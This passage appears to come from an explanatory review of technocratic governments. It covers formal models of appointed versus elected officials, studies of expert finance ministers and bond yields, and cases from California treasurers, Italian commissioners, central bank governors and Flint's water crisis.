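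The advantage of appointed officials should therefore depend on how quickly a policy shows results. Lenders react to a budget within hours, so on this reasoning elected politicians already have good reason to calm them. Appointed officials should have their biggest advantage in slow reforms, such as a pension reform that may take a decade to show its value.

Maskin and Tirole add that a politician who is going to choose the popular option anyway has little reason to pay for a study of its effects, and may spend the money on opinion polls instead. They conclude that appointed officials may be the best people to make technical decisions. But they would leave the most important decisions to elected officials, who care more about being right than about keeping their jobs when a decision is important enough, and whom voters can still remove if they have the wrong aims. They would also give unelected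 officials less discretion than elected ones, since voters cannot replace them based on what their decisions reveal.

These conclusions conflict in a debt crisis, which is both technical and extremely important. The advice on discretion fits a central bank much better than a cabinet of experts with a broad mandate.

Later work suggests that better public information could partly replace technocrats. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, elected officials spend money on interest groups to show that they share the groups' concerns. If voters cannot see how this spending affects the deficit, deficits are larger than they would be under an unelected official. If voters can see the effect but don't know how free-spending the official is, the official may hold spending down to reassure them.

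### Which tasks suit experts

Most technocrats answer to somebody, if only their professional peers. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), assume that top bureaucrats want their peers to think they are capable, while politicians want to be re-elected. Results depend on ability, effort and luck, but outsiders see only the results. A politician only needs a result good enough to beat what voters expect from a challenger, whereas every improvement helps an expert's reputation.

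This difference matters most when people vary widely in their ability to do the job. A good result is then strong evidence of talent, so the expert works harder. The politician works less, because the election depends more on ability. For example, suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of ability is 0.5, an extra unit of effort in the model is worth 0.20 to the expert and 0.36 to the politician. If the standard deviation of ability is 2, the figures are 0.80 and 0.18. Alesina and Tabellini think ability usually varies more in harder tasks, so they prefer experts for them.

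A companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, considers officials with several tasks. It favours unelected officials in three situations:

- **Short-termism.** The costs of a policy come before an election and the benefits come after it.
- **Promises that are hard to keep.** A government may promise lenders that it will repay, then find that voters would prefer a default once the money has arrived. An official with a fixed mission is less tempted to break the promise.
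- **Strong vested interests.** An industry or other group has a lot to gain from the decision and can offer politicians campaign money.

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a 2005 draft by Alesina and Tabellini, favours politicians when the public's preferences are uncertain or when a policy's losers need compensation. An expert's mission has to be defined in advance, and an expert who is judged on that mission will pursue it even after the public wants something else. A politician who needs votes from both the winners and the losers of a reform has a reason to compensate the losers, but an expert whose peers look only at total output does not, because moving money between groups leaves the total unchanged. The draft suggests combining the two, with politicians setting the goal and experts choosing the means, as when the British government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England sets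 interest rates.

Two of these arguments fit technocratic governments badly. According to the draft, bureaucrats can be expected to take a longer view partly because they often serve longer than an electoral cycle, but most technocratic governments last less than a year. The draft also argues that politicians are preferable where law enforcement is weak and corruption widespread, but those are the conditions in which European countries have most often appointed technocratic cabinets.

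A politician who must divide a sum among three voters and needs two of their votes gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An expert instructed to be fair would give each a third, and voters who did not know whether they would be left out would prefer the expert. But if nobody can write clear instructions or trust the expert to follow them, cautious voters are safer with the politician, who has to please a majority.

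Politicians decide what to delegate, and they need not follow this advice. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2005), they tend to hand over risky tasks, so that someone else takes the blame for bad luck, and to keep control over who gets money, because that helps them build a winning coalition. The paper uses this to explain why governments delegate interest rates but not taxes and spending. A full technocratic government is an exception, since its ministers control the whole budget. Politicians may accept this in a debt crisis because there are mostly losses to share out, and imposing losses wins few votes.

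### Why rival parties agree to step aside

Merzoni and Trombetta (2024), in *The Political Economy of Technocratic Governments*, built what they believe is the first formal model of this exception. A governing party and an opposition party must divide a budget between their own voters and projects that benefit everyone. Each party likes the common projects, prefers spending on its own voters, and dislikes spending on its rival's voters. The governing party can propose a deal that the opposition will accept, or try to force through a budget that serves only its own side. If it tries to force a budget through, the opposition obstructs, which wastes part of the money and may defeat the proposal. The parties can also agree to let technocrats write the budget.

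In an invented example of how the parties choose, the budget is 100 units. Each unit spent on common projects gives both parties 0.4 points. Each unit spent on one party's voters gives that party 0.6 points and takes 0.3 from its rival. At present all the money goes to common projects, so each party gets 40 points. Obstruction wastes 10 units, and the government has an even chance of winning the fight. If it wins, it spends the remaining 90 units on its own voters and gets 54 points. If it loses, it gets 36, so its average is 45.

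| Invented example | Government's points | Opposition's points |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise: 10 for the government's voters, 90 for common projects | 42 | 33 |
| Government tries to force its own budget through | 45 | 4.5 |
| Technocrats enlarge the budget to 120 and spend it all on common projects | 48 | 48 |

The government gives up the right to propose the budget, and so the chance to reward its own voters. The opposition gives up its power to obstruct and the concessions it could win by threatening to use it. In return, each party gets a share of a larger budget and an assurance that its rival will not spend the money on its own supporters. The government is harder to persuade because it has more to lose. In this example, it agrees only if the technocrats can enlarge the budget by at least 12.5%.

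If the government had a 90% chance of winning the fight, it could expect about 52 points from forcing its budget through, and would demand an increase of about 30%. Governments with a weak hold on parliament should therefore accept technocrats more readily. Merzoni and Trombetta also show that technocrats no more competent than politicians would never get the job, even if perfectly impartial. But the increase can come from recovery after a crisis rather than from brilliant management, so a deeper crisis makes both parties more willing to step aside.

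The government and the opposition can fail to agree on technocrats even when both would gain from it. Each can veto them, so if each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by agreeing. The opposition will also refuse if it thinks the technocrats favour the government's voters too strongly.

When parties are more polarised, a government that intends to fight has more reason to accept technocrats, because it would suffer more from a budget that benefits its rival. Using data from 1989 to 2015, Merzoni and Trombetta found that European countries were more likely to have a technocratic government in years when their societies were more polarised. They call this evidence suggestive, and Wratil and Pastorella, who measured polarisation differently, found no such effect.

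In an extension of the model, technocrats work hard only to improve their reputations. An expert who already has an excellent reputation has little to gain and may work less hard in office, so parties may prefer not to appoint them. This is a problem for governments that choose famous economists to reassure lenders, a motive that other economists have modelled as a signal of commitment.

### Predictions for crises

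Together, the models imply several things that evidence could confirm or refute:

1. Appointed officials should have their largest advantage over elected ones when results take years to appear, and little or none when voters can judge the results before the next election.
2. Experts should do better when the goal is clear and stable, such as avoiding default, than when the public's priorities shift during the crisis, as they may in an epidemic.
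3. In equally severe crises, expert cabinets should do less than party cabinets to compensate the people who lose from their reforms.
4. Parties should appoint technocrats more often when the crisis is deep and the government is weak in parliament. Pastorella's statistics support the part about crises but cover too few cases to settle the part about parliaments.
5. Ministers who still have a professional reputation to make should achieve more than equally able ministers whose reputation is already secure.

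The selection problem affects tests of the first three predictions in particular, because they compare how experts and politicians perform.

### What the models assume away

Unlike the judges in Maskin and Tirole's model, technocratic ministers can lose their jobs. The parties in parliament still face voters, and if they threaten to bring down the cabinet over an unpopular reform, they can reintroduce the pandering that appointment was supposed to prevent. Some technocrats also hope for a political career, which gives them a direct reason to court voters.

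Alesina and Tabellini assume that an expert's peers reward success at the assigned task. Peers might instead reward loyalty to the profession's favourite theory, or a future employer might reward favours to its industry. Merzoni and Trombetta leave voters out of their model, so it cannot show whether parties escape blame by stepping aside or lose support for doing so. They suggest that voters may be worse off, because they have fewer chances to learn about their politicians while technocrats govern.

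The most important assumption is that someone can verify an expert's competence and aims. In the pandering example, appointment is better if p exceeds 0.6, but nobody can look up p for a particular economist. The example also assumes that the official always knows the right answer. Suppose instead that the official shares the public's aims with probability 0.7 but identifies the right option only 75% of the time. The probability that the official shares the public's aims and chooses correctly is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The probability that the official has opposed aims but helps the public by mistake is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The total is 0.6, no better than pandering.

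In Merzoni and Trombetta's model, parties likewise know in advance how much the technocrats will enlarge the budget. Real parties have to guess from careers and qualifications, which Tetlock's research suggests are poor guides to judgement. They are most likely to guess wrong when results are slow to appear, because an expert's past decisions will have left little evidence. Maskin and Tirole's case for appointment is also strongest for decisions with slow results.

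## Statistical studies of expert ministers

Lenders in a debt crisis have to judge a new finance minister's competence and intentions before there are any results, a problem that the formal models assume away. The interest rate they demand reflects their judgement daily, which makes finance ministers the easiest technocrats to study statistically. In *When Technocratic Appointments Signal Credibility* (2021), Alexiadou, Spaniel and Gunaydin asked whether governments in Europe could borrow more cheaply after appointing a technocratic finance minister.

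### Why a sacrifice might reassure lenders

Alexiadou and colleagues argue that lenders care about the appointment of an expert finance minister, even though the prime minister can dismiss the minister at any time, because it reveals the prime minister's priorities. A party politician in the post keeps the party's members of parliament in line, explains the budget to voters and has jobs to hand out. A prime minister who gives up these advantages must care a good deal about cheaper credit.

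Leaders can sacrifice a lot politically when they appoint an expert minister. In March 2001, during a crisis in which the Turkish lira lost nearly half its value, Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit put Kemal Derviş, a senior World Bank economist, in charge of the economy. Within a day the chief banking regulator, a close ally of Ecevit, resigned in protest at having to work under Derviş. Derviş then replaced the political appointees who ran Turk Telekom, which led to open conflict with the communications minister, whose party had controlled the company.

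In one model, some prime ministers care more than others about repaying debt, and lenders cannot tell which ones do. The prime minister first appoints either a loyal party politician or a technocrat. Lenders then set an interest rate, and the prime minister divides the budget between repayment and social spending.

Suppose a country owes 100 units. Lenders would charge 6 units of interest if they knew the prime minister was committed to repayment and 10 if they knew he or she was not, so the country pays 4 extra units if lenders mistake a committed prime minister for an uncommitted one. A committed prime minister minds each unit of extra debt three times as much as an uncommitted one does.

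| Invented example | Pain of paying the higher rate | Value of a loyalist at finance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed prime minister | 12 points | 8 points | Technocrat |
| Less committed prime minister | 4 points | 8 points | Loyalist |

Lenders who see a technocrat appointed can infer that the prime minister is committed, so they charge the lower rate. This inference holds only if a loyalist is worth between 4 and 12 points. If the value were 2, both prime ministers would appoint technocrats, and if it were 15, neither would, so in both cases lenders would learn nothing from the choice.

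In calm times lenders expect repayment whoever governs, so the two rates are close. If they differed by only 1 unit, the committed prime minister would lose 3 points by paying the higher rate, too little to justify giving up a loyalist. The model therefore predicts that technocrats lower borrowing costs in financial crises and make little difference otherwise.

This argument does not depend on what the technocrat knows or does. The model also describes a party leader who gives up one ministry, which fits Ecevit better than it fits Monti's cabinet, where the parties gave up every post.

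### Measuring the reaction

The data cover 283 appointments of finance ministers in 21 European countries between 1991 and 2012. Alexiadou and colleagues classify ministers as technocrats if they had never held elective office, even locally, and had worked as economists or had a doctorate in economics. Unlike McDonnell and Valbruzzi's definition, this one has no separate test for party membership. Technopols had the same economic background but had held elective office. On average, 15% of the ministers were technocrats, 27% were technopols and 44% were elected politicians without a background in economics. These shares add up to 86%, and an unelected minister who was not an economist would fit none of the three definitions.

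The outcome is the yield on government bonds, the annual return that investors get by buying them at the current price. It is roughly the rate at which the government could borrow more. Yields move for many reasons, so the researchers used an event study, which estimates what the yield would have been without the event and subtracts that from the actual yield. They called the difference the abnormal yield.

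The benchmark was the German bond yield. For example, if a country's yield was always 2 percentage points plus 1.5 times the German yield between 60 and 30 days before an appointment, and the German yield is 2% in the week of the appointment, the country's expected yield that week is 5%. If its actual yield averages 4%, the abnormal yield is −1 percentage point.

Using abnormal yields helps with the selection problem, because it compares a country in deep trouble with the same country a few weeks earlier. The expected yield already reflects anything lenders knew by then. The researchers compared abnormal yields after different kinds of appointment, allowing for elections, changes of prime minister, deficits, inflation, euro membership and International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes.

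### What happened to borrowing costs

| Appointments analysed | Number | Period | Effect of a technocrat in a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 283 | 7 days | −1.15 points |
| All | 283 | 6 months | −0.98 points |
| Reshuffles only | 156 | 7 days | −1.78 points |
| Southern and Eastern Europe only | 168 | 7 days | −1.27 points |
| Crisis years only | 50 | 7 days | −1.48 points |

Outside financial crises, technocrats had no detectable effect. The larger effect in reshuffles makes sense if lenders react to news. After an election, lenders can often guess who will get the finance ministry, but a prime minister usually announces a reshuffle on the day. Part of the gap also comes from lenders' alarm at party appointments. In crises, yields rose by about a point on the first day after a government appointed an elected politician with no economics background, and kept rising for the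 next 20 days.

A fall of one percentage point in bond yields can save a heavily indebted state a lot of money. A government that refinances €50 billion of debt at the lower rate saves €500 million a year until the new bonds fall due. The saving applies only to new borrowing, so a brief fall in yields helps little unless the government sells bonds while it lasts.

The case of Yannis Stournaras is supposed to isolate the effect. In June 2012 the new Greek prime minister, Antonis Samaras, had already formed a government when his first choice as finance minister withdrew because of ill health. He then chose Stournaras, an economics professor who had never held elective office. The governing parties and most voters wanted to renegotiate the country's bailout, and many senior ministers disliked the choice. Greece's ten-year bond yield fell significantly the day after the press reported his name,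 and fell by nearly half a percentage point when the government confirmed the appointment on 5 July.

Both falls are hard to attribute to the same news. If lenders already knew about Stournaras in June, they learned little from the confirmation, and something else may have moved the yield in July.

### Expertise or distance from elections

Technopols had no detectable effect on yields, in a crisis or otherwise. Like the technocrats, almost all of them came from universities and only a few from finance. If lenders wanted a skilled economist in charge, either kind of minister should have reassured them. Alexiadou and colleagues conclude that lenders reward independence from elections more than expertise.

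The study found that expertise alone did not reassure lenders. It could not test whether independence alone would have, because every technocrat in it was both an economist and an outsider to electoral politics. A diplomat or judge with no background in economics might have had no effect, or might have alarmed lenders.

The result for technopols is also less certain in the crisis years. In the full sample, there is no sign that they lowered yields. Among the 50 crisis appointments, the estimated fall is 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. That range includes the 1.6-point fall estimated for technocrats in the same analysis.

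These figures are based on few technocrats. Technocrats made up 15% of the whole sample and 26% in West European finance ministries after 2008. If their share of the 50 crisis appointments was between those two figures, the crisis result rests on about 8 to 13 people. The researchers found that no single country produced the result, but so few cases cannot show whether it would hold in the next crisis.

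Rescue programmes are a more serious difficulty, because governments often appoint a technocrat while they are negotiating a loan. In Turkey, for example, which is not in the sample, Derviş took office when the country needed a new IMF loan. The analysis controls for whether a country was under an IMF programme, and yields were about 0.7 points higher in countries that were. But this control captures only the average effect of having a programme, so it does not remove the effect of a loan agreement or central bank announcement in the same week as the appointment.

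The paper equates a three-day window with seven days and a 90-day window with six months, which suggests that both windows include days before the appointment. If so, about half of the days in the six-month average fall before the technocrat took office, so the average is weak evidence that the effect lasts.

It does not seem common for prime ministers to try to fool lenders by appointing a technocratic finance minister and dismissing them once yields have fallen. In crises, technocratic finance ministers stayed in office for an average of 738 days, compared with 670 for partisan ones. In normal times, technocrats averaged 721 days and partisans 873. Technocratic finance ministers lasted much longer than technocratic ministers in general, half of whom leave within about a year.

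### What technocrats do in office

The fall in yields reflects what lenders expect a government to do. *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, a review by Alexiadou, found little research on what technocrats actually do in office. In 13 West European countries, social spending was more likely to fall when the finance minister was a technocrat, even after allowing for financial crises. McDonnell and Valbruzzi found that technocrat-led governments tended to pass market-friendly labour reforms, but there had been only 13 such governments.

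Later work compares technocrats with other experts, with mixed results. Alexiadou's *Technocrats in Cabinets*, which covers 25 years of European ministers, reports that technocrats cut welfare and liberalised labour markets more than either expert or partisan ministers, especially in crises. That fits the idea that a minister's career matters as well as training. But initial results in Alexiadou's *Who's to Blame?*, which covers 13 countries since 1980, show that experienced ministers with a background in economics, or technopols, also cut welfare. Lenders may react differently to technocrats and technopols even though both reduce spending.

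It is harder to establish whether technocrats cause the cuts, because prime ministers may appoint them to carry out reforms they already want. Aart Jan de Geus, a trade union official who belonged to no party, became the Dutch employment minister in the early 2000s. He told Alexiadou that the prime minister wanted reforms that the older generation of Christian Democrats opposed, then looked for somebody to carry them out and asked him. He also said that personal attacks could not stop him because he owed nobody any favours. He succeeded in reforming the disability system.

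The signalling model also implies that spending would fall after technocratic appointments even if the technocrats changed nothing. In the model, only prime ministers who already intend to repay appoint technocrats, and the prime minister still decides the budget. To isolate the technocrats' effect on cuts, a study would have to compare governments with the same intentions, but nobody can observe intentions directly.

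Economists have governed more often in Latin America, so the evidence there goes back further. Kaplan (2016), in *Partisan Technocratic Cycles in Latin America*, studied economic advisers in 16 countries from 1960 to 2011, counting ministers, presidential advisers and central bank governors whether or not they belonged to a party. Left-wing governments tended to choose mainstream economists in downturns, when they needed to look credible, and budgets then tightened. In booms they chose advisers who cared more about growth, and fiscal discipline weakened. Kaplan adds in *Fighting Past Economic Wars* that presidents of countries with a history of crises are more likely to appoint mainstream economists who pursue balanced budgets. A country that has been through hyperinflation or default may want tight budgets anyway, so here too the appointment may be a result of the policy.

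Experts can also gain influence beyond their mandates. Eduardo Dargent found this in Colombia and Peru, according to Alexiadou's summary of his research. Technocrats there excluded less-trained officials from decisions, built institutions that protected their own posts and formed alliances outside government. Ben Ross Schneider expected their power to last only while a president needs investors' confidence. Both could be right about different countries, since a government with few trained civil servants will find its experts harder to replace.

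### Do economists in power bring faster growth?

A debt crisis also hurts growth and jobs, and Alexiadou and colleagues say that the longer-term policy effects of technocratic appointments remain unknown. The closest evidence comes from studies of national leaders with different educations. Most of these leaders were politicians, so the studies are mainly about the value of training and provide little evidence about the value of being unelected.

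Li, Xi and Yao (2018), in *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization*, found that better-educated leaders in more than 140 countries liberalised their economies more. The effects were clearest for leaders who had studied economics or natural science. The result for scientists is hard to explain if leaders liberalise because economics courses teach them to. A scientific education may change how leaders think about policy in general, or people who study science may already be more inclined to liberalise, although the researchers' tests count against the second explanation.

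Brown's *Economic Leadership and Growth* (2017) compared economic growth under 1,681 heads of government in 146 economies between 1950 and 2014. Growth averaged 2.49% a year under leaders who had studied economics and 2.08% under others. Because countries might choose economists at particular moments, Brown also examined elections won by 2% of the vote or less, where chance largely decides the winner. When such an election replaced a leader without economics training, growth in the first year rose by 1.53 percentage points if the new leader had studied economics and fell by 1.24 points if not.

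A gap of 2.8 points in one year is larger than the average growth rate in the whole sample, and few policies work that quickly, so it is hard to believe that a leader's degree would normally have this effect. Brown's explanation is that investors expect an economist to cut the top rate of income tax and start investing before the cut happens. That is plausible for some countries, but the growth would then come from an expected tax cut rather than from skilled management. Brown also found no significant fall in growth when someone without economics training replaced an economist. The benefits may last, or the rise may have had less to do with the leader than it seemed.

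Hira (2007) found no evidence that leaders with economics training improve long-run performance. Brown replies that long-run growth is the wrong measure, because the median leader stays in office for only three years and any long period mixes the effects of several leaders. The objection is fair, but it also means that Brown's results cannot show whether economists leave a country richer ten years later.

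Other studies have examined leaders' education in general. Their method goes back to Jones and Olken (2005), who used deaths in office in *Do Leaders Matter?* to test whether leaders affect growth. Since natural deaths do not follow the business cycle, a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found that leaders do affect growth, particularly in autocracies, where fewer people can stop them. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) applied the method to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, including leaders who left because of terminal illness. They estimate that growth fell by 0.71 percentage points when a leader with a postgraduate degree departed, compared with 0.05 points for other leaders.

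Leaders' education is not randomly assigned, even when death makes the timing of their departure random. Countries that choose leaders with doctorates may differ from other countries, and those leaders may owe their success to other advantages, such as talent or family connections.

Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reached a very different conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They compared politicians with and without degrees among national leaders, candidates in close elections to the US Congress, and Brazilian mayors whose finances the government had audited at random. Those with degrees did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or avoid corruption more often. The other study was of postgraduate degrees, which far fewer politicians have than first degrees. Even so, the null results in all three settings make it risky to use education to predict how well someone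 will govern.

Evidence from local government is divided too. Pelzl and Poelhekke's *Electing Educated Leaders During Democratization* found that manufacturing employment in Indonesian districts fell by 5% in the first few years after democratisation if voters elected a mayor without a college education, and stayed constant if the mayor had one. The less-educated mayors raised local taxes much more and provided worse infrastructure. In Brazil, by contrast, Bastos and Sánchez's *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics* (2025) found that highly educated leaders were no more likely to win re-election, so voters did not seem to think they had governed better.

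These disagreements arise partly because any one leader's effect is hard to detect. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) found that few national leaders had a statistically detectable effect on growth, and that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless for measuring the leader's contribution. If that is true of leaders who govern for many years, nobody can judge a one-year technocratic cabinet from growth figures alone.

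### Whether a lower yield or a reform counts as success

Suppose the two prime ministers in the invented example have the same budget, but the committed one repays 20 units of debt and the other repays 10. Including interest, debt in the committed prime minister's country falls from 106 units to 86, while debt in the other country falls from 110 to 100. Citizens of the first country end up with 14 units less debt, but 10 of those units come from social spending they gave up, and only the other 4 are a gain from the cheaper credit that lower yields bring.

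Whether that is a good bargain depends on who used the lost services and how badly they needed them. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending cuts deepen a recession. If a state cannot realistically repay its debt, restructuring might serve citizens better, even though the announcement would push yields up. A lower yield is good evidence that a government has calmed its lenders, which may be the most urgent task in a sudden panic, but it is much weaker evidence that the government has made the country better off.

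Economists who recommend structural reforms expect stronger market incentives to increase investment and speed up the adoption of new technology, as Furceri, Ostry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating the treacherous political economy of structural reform*. But the IMF's *The Political Costs of Reforms* cautions that the gains may appear only in the longer term, while the short-run effects on who wins and loses can be large. The number of reforms passed therefore measures how far a government followed economists' advice, but not whether the advice was right or whether the country could bear the losses.

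Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, appointed the technocrat Sebastian Vlădescu as finance minister to negotiate an IMF loan. Vlădescu oversaw a 25% cut in public sector pay, a 15% cut in benefits and a five-point rise in value-added tax. A lender could regard these measures as a success, but within a year the cabinet had become so unpopular that Boc dismissed Vlădescu and four other ministers.

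## Comparisons of elected and appointed officials in the same job

Studies of finance ministers cover only a few dozen technocrats, and it is hard to separate what a minister achieves from what the prime minister already wanted. Local governments and central banks allow cleaner comparisons. There are hundreds of cities and dozens of central banks, so one unusual case matters less. Officials in the same post do the same work whether elected or appointed, whereas a technocratic cabinet in a debt crisis and a party cabinet in a calm year face very different tasks. Sometimes the choice between an elected and an appointed official is also nearly random, which removes most of the selection problem.

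These comparisons are limited because the jobs are much smaller than governing a country. A city treasurer, for example, doesn't have to decide whether pensioners or bondholders should lose money.

### City treasurers in California

City treasurers in California manage their cities' cash and debt. They don't decide how much a city spends or borrows, but they influence how much interest it pays. Cities that follow the state's general law all began with elected treasurers, but a city council can hold a referendum on making the job appointed. If a majority agrees, the council chooses the next treasurer when the elected one's term ends. A candidate for election only has to live in the city and, usually, have no criminal conviction, while a council can look for someone who understands public debt.

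Whalley (2010), in *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, found that cities with elected treasurers paid over 15% more interest on their debts than cities with appointed ones. But the cities with elected treasurers also had more debt and poorer, less educated residents, so lenders might have charged them more whoever managed their borrowing.

Whalley therefore turned to the referendums. As in the close elections that Brown studied, chance largely decides a narrow vote, so a city where 51% of voters choose an appointed treasurer is probably much like a city where 49% do. If cities just above 50% then have clearly lower interest costs than cities just below it, the switch to an appointed treasurer is the most likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

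Between 1995 and 2006, 31 cities held 36 of these referendums, ten of which passed. Whalley used all of them, fitted a line relating interest costs to the share of yes votes, and measured the drop at 50%. Appointment cut the average interest rate by 19% with a straight line and by 23% with a more flexible curve. Whalley's summary gives a range of 13% to 23%, but the 13% comes from a comparison that adjusts for income, education and similar differences and ignores how close the votes were. The published version, *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (Whalley 2013), puts the saving at 19% to 31%.

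A 19% cut saved the average city about $250,000 a year, or $8 per resident. Before the referendums, interest costs did not differ significantly between cities that would narrowly pass them and cities that would narrowly reject them, which supports the assumption that the two groups were alike. The estimate is imprecise because only ten cities' votes led to a change. Without adjustments for city characteristics, the estimated drop in the interest rate was 0.89 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

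Most of the saving came from refinancing, or replacing old, expensive debt with new debt when interest rates fall. Doing this well takes expertise and constant attention to the markets. A treasurer who misses the chance loses few votes, because hardly anyone notices. This fits the formal models, which favour appointed officials for technical work that voters cannot easily judge. The gains may shrink with time, since a new treasurer who inherits a backlog of expensive debt can refinance it only once.

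Whalley could not tell whether appointed treasurers did better because they knew more or because they answered to a council instead of voters. Appointed treasurers often have a master's degree in business or public policy, but when Whalley asked cities for their treasurers' qualifications, the records were too patchy to use.

Appointed officials do not do better in every job. Whalley cites earlier research finding that elected electricity regulators set lower prices than appointed ones. Lower prices benefit customers now, but a regulator pandering to voters could set them too low to pay for maintenance. A city's interest costs are easier to interpret, because paying less for the same debt benefits nearly everyone there.

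### Commissioners in Italian towns

In Italy, the prefect, who represents the interior ministry locally, replaces a town's mayor and entire council with an appointed commissioner if the mayor dies or resigns, half the councillors leave, or the council does not approve its accounts on time. The commissioner runs the town until the next election. *Local government and political turbulences* (Falivena, Giosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law does not strictly require expertise and that the commissioner usually comes from the prefect's own office.

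Commissioners therefore provide a rough test of what happens when an official has no voters to please but is not necessarily a specialist. *The impact of political and non-political officials on the financial management* (Resce, 2022) compares commissioners with elected mayors in 7,826 municipalities from 2007 to 2018. Towns that lose their mayor may already be badly run, so Resce compared changes over time instead of levels. For example, if tax collection rose by 5 points in towns with commissioners and by 2 points in similar towns with mayors, this method would attribute the 3-point difference to the commissioners. Resce used machine learning to estimate what would have happened in each town without a commissioner.

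Commissioners raised more money locally and collected more of what residents owed. Resce argues that mayors prefer to fund services with money from outside the town because local taxes lose them votes, a concern commissioners don't have.

Whether this counts as better government depends on where the money comes from. Suppose a town spends €10 million a year and raises €4 million of it locally. If a commissioner increases local revenue to €5 million, the town depends less on taxpayers elsewhere, but its own residents pay €1 million more. Few people would object if the extra million came from residents who had been dodging their bills. Raising the tax rate, however, is a political choice, and residents might reasonably have preferred fewer services.

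Falivena and colleagues studied the accounts of towns that had commissioners between 2017 and 2020. They found an overall improvement in financial independence, available cash, operating results and the collection of money owed, with the largest gains after the commissioner had left. They take this as a sign that a commissioner's influence outlasts the appointment, which is plausible because a new collection system can take a year or two to bring in money.

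Their evidence is weaker than Resce's, though, because they compared the same towns before, during and after the appointment, without a group of towns that kept their mayors. Elected politicians were also back in charge when the largest gains appeared, so they may deserve some of the credit. The pandemic also upset public finances everywhere in the middle of the period. Falivena and colleagues cite research on similar takeovers of struggling cities by American states, which found improvements that did not last.

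### Central bank governors

No country in these studies elects its central bank governor, so the useful comparison is between governors politicians chose for political reasons and governors who took over in the normal way. In an IMF working paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They read news reports about every change that did not follow routine procedures, and each judged the motives independently. They classified 50 changes as politically motivated, 45 of them in emerging markets.

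India's change of central bank governor in 2016 counts as political because politicians had publicly attacked Raghuram Rajan before he left. Philipp Hildebrand's departure as Swiss governor in 2012 does not, because he resigned over a scandal involving his wife's currency trading. At the start of their terms, 30% of the political appointees belonged to a party, compared with about 4% of the others. The political appointees were also less likely to have a doctorate or a career in central banking.

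After a government announced a politically motivated change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. Lower rates encourage people to borrow and spend, and higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper still. If the interest rate falls from 5% to 4% while expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the real cost of a loan drops from 3% to 1%. Forecasts of long-term growth did not change, so the gain seems to have been temporary. The growth comes before the damage from inflation, which helps explain why politicians keep interfering with central banks.

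The effects were largest when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as being willing to finance the government directly. Long-term inflation forecasts then rose by about one percentage point more than in comparable countries. Interest rates still fell and inflation still rose when the new governor was orthodox and well qualified, so expertise did not fully make up for the loss of independence. Similarly, technopols reassured lenders less than technocratic finance ministers did.

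A government that pushes out its central bank governor may already be in economic trouble, and the study's adjustments could account only for trouble that showed up in its data. The study's category also mixes different kinds of interference. It includes Argentina in 2015, where the incoming president, Mauricio Macri, said the governor was not qualified and nominated a replacement. Some supporters of expert rule would welcome a change made for that reason.

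*The Credibility Premium* (Alter, Bersch and colleagues, 2026), a second IMF working paper, covers emerging and developing economies and measures central bank independence by what the law says, for example whether the bank may lend to the government. On a scale from 0 to 1, each extra 0.1 of legal independence went with five-year borrowing costs 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower, against an average of about 8.9%. This is a correlation in 40 countries, and governments that strengthen their central banks may be improving other institutions at the same time.

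The link faded in global crises, when investors seem to pay less attention to differences between countries. Technocratic finance ministers, by contrast, lowered borrowing costs only in crises. One possible reason for the difference is that a minister's appointment is news to lenders, who have usually known about a central bank's legal status for years.

Politicians can also get around legal protection because they still choose the governor. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) examined 316 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 289 academic economists. Appointments became more political after reforms that gave central banks more independence, apparently because politicians who could no longer give orders put their own people in charge instead. This happened less in countries joining the European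 Union or with an IMF programme. Inflation was lower, and debt and currency crises were fewer, under governors whom observers saw as independent when they took office. Bolhuis and colleagues likewise found that political changes of governor were about as common in countries with strong legal protection as in those with weak protection.

### Flint's emergency managers

The best-known failure of appointed local officials happened in Flint, a poor and mostly black city in Michigan. Since 1988, Michigan law has let the state put a manager in charge of a city in financial trouble. The state strengthened the law in 2011, voters repealed it in 2012, and the legislature passed a new version within weeks. Four managers ran Flint between 2011 and 2015, and the elected council had almost no power.

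To save money, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit in April 2014 and began treating its own water from the Flint River. A column for Michigan Public (2016) attributes the decision to Ed Kurtz, the second manager. Some elected local leaders supported and even celebrated the switch, but the news organisation Bridge Michigan reports that only the managers had the authority to make it.

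The river water needed corrosion control, a treatment that stops water from eating away the protective layer inside old pipes. According to Smith (2016), the state's environmental regulators told Flint not to use it. Lead from the pipes then got into the tap water, and more than 100,000 people were exposed to lead and other contaminants. The managers shared responsibility for this mistake with the regulators, a standing expert body whose job was to get this kind of question right.

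Residents complained about the colour, taste and smell of the water almost immediately. In March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water, but the vote was largely symbolic. Jerry Ambrose, the manager at the time, rejected it, saying the city could not afford the change. The terms of a state loan that year also barred Flint from switching back without the state's permission. According to *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice*, one of the governor's senior aides warned about lead, but the state health department replied that the water was safe.

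Residents and paediatricians outside the government gathered the evidence that proved the contamination, and a reporter working for the American Civil Liberties Union broke the story of the high lead levels. In October 2015, eighteen months after the switch, the state admitted that the water contained lead, and Governor Rick Snyder approved the return to Detroit's supply.

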